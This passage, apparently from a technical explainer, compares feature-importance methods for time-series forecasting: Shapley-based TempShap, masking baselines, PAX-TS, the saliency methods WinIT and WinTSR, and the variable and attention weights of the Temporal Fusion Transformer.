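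Shapley values can change substantially with the choice of players. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with whole variables as players, the redundant pair's Shapley values added up to about three and a half times its joint value. The values for all players still added up to the required total, but that rule doesn't fix the sum for any one group. They suggest that removing the whole history of one copy creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, the same extrapolation problem that affects permutation.

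One test compared TempShap's importance rankings with those from two other methods. The first masks each reading on its own and records the rise in error, and the second, PAX-TS, measures how forecasts respond to small local changes in the input. The test removed readings in order of importance, 10 per cent at a time, and scored each ranking by how quickly the forecasts got worse. It covered three datasets, three types of model and three training seeds, for a total of 27 runs.

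| How removed readings were filled | TempShap beat one-at-a-time masking | TempShap beat PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|
| With the training average | 26 of 27 runs | 24 of 27 runs |
| With a prediction from the remaining readings | 11 of 27 runs | 3 of 27 runs |

TempShap's advantage over one-at-a-time masking disappeared when the filled-in values were consistent with the rest of the window. The prediction method worked poorly on the transformer data, but even without that dataset, TempShap beat one-at-a-time masking in only 5 of 18 runs. Zhao and colleagues report this reversal and leave its cause as an open question.

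Filling in removed values with predictions is closer to what a forecaster faces after deleting a variable, because the remaining inputs can then replace part of the lost information, as with ghost variables. The result from filling in averages mainly shows that TempShap finds the readings whose removal most hurts the performance of a model that can't adapt to their absence.

Neither test involved retraining a model, and the one-at-a-time baseline masked single readings in a fixed model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a Shapley ranking or a leave-one-variable-out ranking is better for choosing inputs. Testing that would require retraining the forecaster on each ranking's top inputs and comparing the errors on later data.

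### Saliency methods and built-in weights

Saliency methods score each part of an input by how much it affects the model's output. WinIT, one of those designed for time series, comes from *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (2023) and accounts for the dependence between successive readings of one variable. To score a reading, it takes the difference between the effect of removing a stretch of readings that includes it and the effect of removing the rest of that stretch. It then summarises each variable's importance over a window of past time steps.

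*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) uses a simpler calculation. It first masks all the variables at one time step and records how much the forecast changes. Then it masks a single variable at that step and records the change again. The variable's score at that step is the product of the two changes, so it is high only if both the variable and the time step matter.

The WinTSR paper compared its method with ten others, including WinIT, on five neural networks and three datasets. Two of the datasets were for forecasting, with 96 hours of electricity use or road traffic as input and the next 24 hours as output. On all three datasets, WinTSR had the best average rank and plain masking of one reading at a time came second. For the network with the lowest error, most methods gave the highest scores to the latest hour and to the same hour on the previous day.

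These scores describe the model's behaviour, not its accuracy. Even to evaluate the scores in the forecasting tests, Islam and Fox masked the top-scoring readings and measured only how far the forecasts moved. A reading that pushed every forecast in the wrong direction could score as highly as one that improved them all.

Some networks produce importance weights as part of the forecast. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, by Lim, Arık and colleagues, gives each variable a weight at each time step and multiplies its processed version of the variable by that weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1 across variables. Separate attention weights show how much the forecast draws on each past time step. An analyst gets both sets of weights from a single trained model without extra computation.

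The weights are hard to compare across variables because the network can also scale the values that it multiplies by them. Consider a simplified model that gives $x_1$ a weight of 0.8 and $x_2$ a weight of 0.2, but multiplies $x_2$ by 4 beforehand. Its forecast is

$$0.8\,x_1+0.2\,(4x_2)=0.8\,x_1+0.8\,x_2,$$

so the two variables have equal influence despite their unequal weights. Correlated inputs cause a further problem, as with the two thermometers, where almost any division of weight between A and B gives the same forecasts. Two training runs could therefore produce equally accurate models with very different weights.

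Saliency scores and attention weights show which time steps a model uses, whereas deleting a whole series doesn't. A forecaster can combine the two approaches by using a saliency method to find stretches of the window that seem unimportant, such as everything older than two days, then retraining without them to check whether forecasts on later data get worse.
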